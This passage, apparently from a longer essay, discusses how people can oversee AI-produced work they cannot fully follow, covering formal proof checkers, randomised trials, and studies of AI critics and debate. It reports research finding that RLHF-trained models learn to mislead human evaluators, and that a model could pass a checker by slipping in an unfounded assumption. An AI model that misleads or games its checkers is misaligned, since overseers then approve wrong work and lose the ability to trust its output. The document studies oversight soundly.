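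OpenAI published a proof about distances between points under only the company's name, and one of its researchers explained that the whole company had contributed (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). Most publishers refuse to list an AI tool as an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026) agrees in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, and argues that scientists who use such tools must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the work.

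A machine-checked proof weakens one reason for wanting an accountable author, since nobody has to vouch for the steps. Somebody still has to answer for whether the formal statement captures the problem and whether the paper credits the earlier work it builds on. The Fields medallists complain that companies rush out announcements without giving that credit.

### An argument with no proof checker

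No proof checker like Lean exists for the manager's memo. If someone translated the first cause it gives into formal language, a checker would reject the step from "customers are annoyed by a late fee" to "repeat orders fall", the same gap the manager found by writing out the steps. But the model could fix the proof by assuming that customers who pay the fee once never come back. The checker would then accept the argument even if no customer had behaved that way.

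With formal checking, the manager would therefore no longer have to judge the reasoning, but would still need evidence to judge its assumptions about customers.

The manager can also test the recommendation without understanding the argument. The shop could offer free delivery above £30 to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare how often the two halves reorder. This would be a better test than the memo's trial in two regions, where deliveries might also differ in speed. Six weeks may be too short if customers usually reorder every two months.

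A successful trial would justify the offer even if nobody could explain why it worked. It wouldn't show that the memo's explanation was right, because free delivery might also placate customers whose real complaint was late parcels. The manager still couldn't predict what a £4 charge for returns would do.

### Using AI to find AI's mistakes

Where there is no formal check, people can ask another model to look for errors. The main experiments on this are from 2022 to 2024 and used much weaker models than today's. Most tested delegation, in which researchers set the task and a model supplied the whole answer. The experiments measured how well people judged the work while they had help, but not what they understood afterwards.

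AI-written critiques help people find errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer that didn't exist, so they seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

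Both groups of reviewers could have done much of the work themselves. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested people who couldn't, by asking them to choose between two answers to a question about a story they weren't allowed to read. Two models that had read the story each argued for one of the answers, quoting passages as evidence. People chose correctly 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question.

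Some of that gain must come simply from seeing quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) made a fairer comparison, though with human debaters rather than AI. Judges were right 84% of the time when two experts argued opposite sides, and 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. So an opponent helps even when the judge already has an expert to question. In both experiments, though, the only thing the judges lacked was access to the story. Someone who lacks the skill to follow a proof may gain less from hearing two experts argue about it.

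Models can also become better at persuading people without becoming better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to produce answers that earned human approval. People with a few minutes to check each answer approved wrong answers more often than before the training, by about 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 for programming. A critic trained only to sound convincing could cause the same problem.

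In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes a sensible way for a mathematician to use AI critics. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically. The objections save time, but the models can make related errors, so Idrissi doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive. The manager can use the same method but is less able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

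### Where each argument holds

How much an overseer needs to understand depends on what the work is for and whether anyone can check the result without following the reasoning.

| Kind of work | Check that doesn't require following the reasoning | What people still have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
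| A large calculation | Test the answer, as Freivalds did | Whether it was the right calculation |
| A policy the organisation can try out | Run a randomised trial | What to measure, for how long, and what harm the trial could do |
| An explanation of something that has already happened | Only partial ones, such as AI critiques and comparisons with records | The argument, and what it leaves out |
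| Work meant to teach the person doing it | None | The subject itself |

The case for oversight without understanding is strongest in the first three rows, and the Fields medallists' case is strongest in the last. A famous theorem belongs in both the first and last rows, so a mathematician can accept the 9/4 proof and still object to how companies pursue such results. The manager's memo contains a policy and an explanation. The shop can test the policy even if the manager is still unsure of the explanation, but the colleague will ask about the explanation on Thursday.
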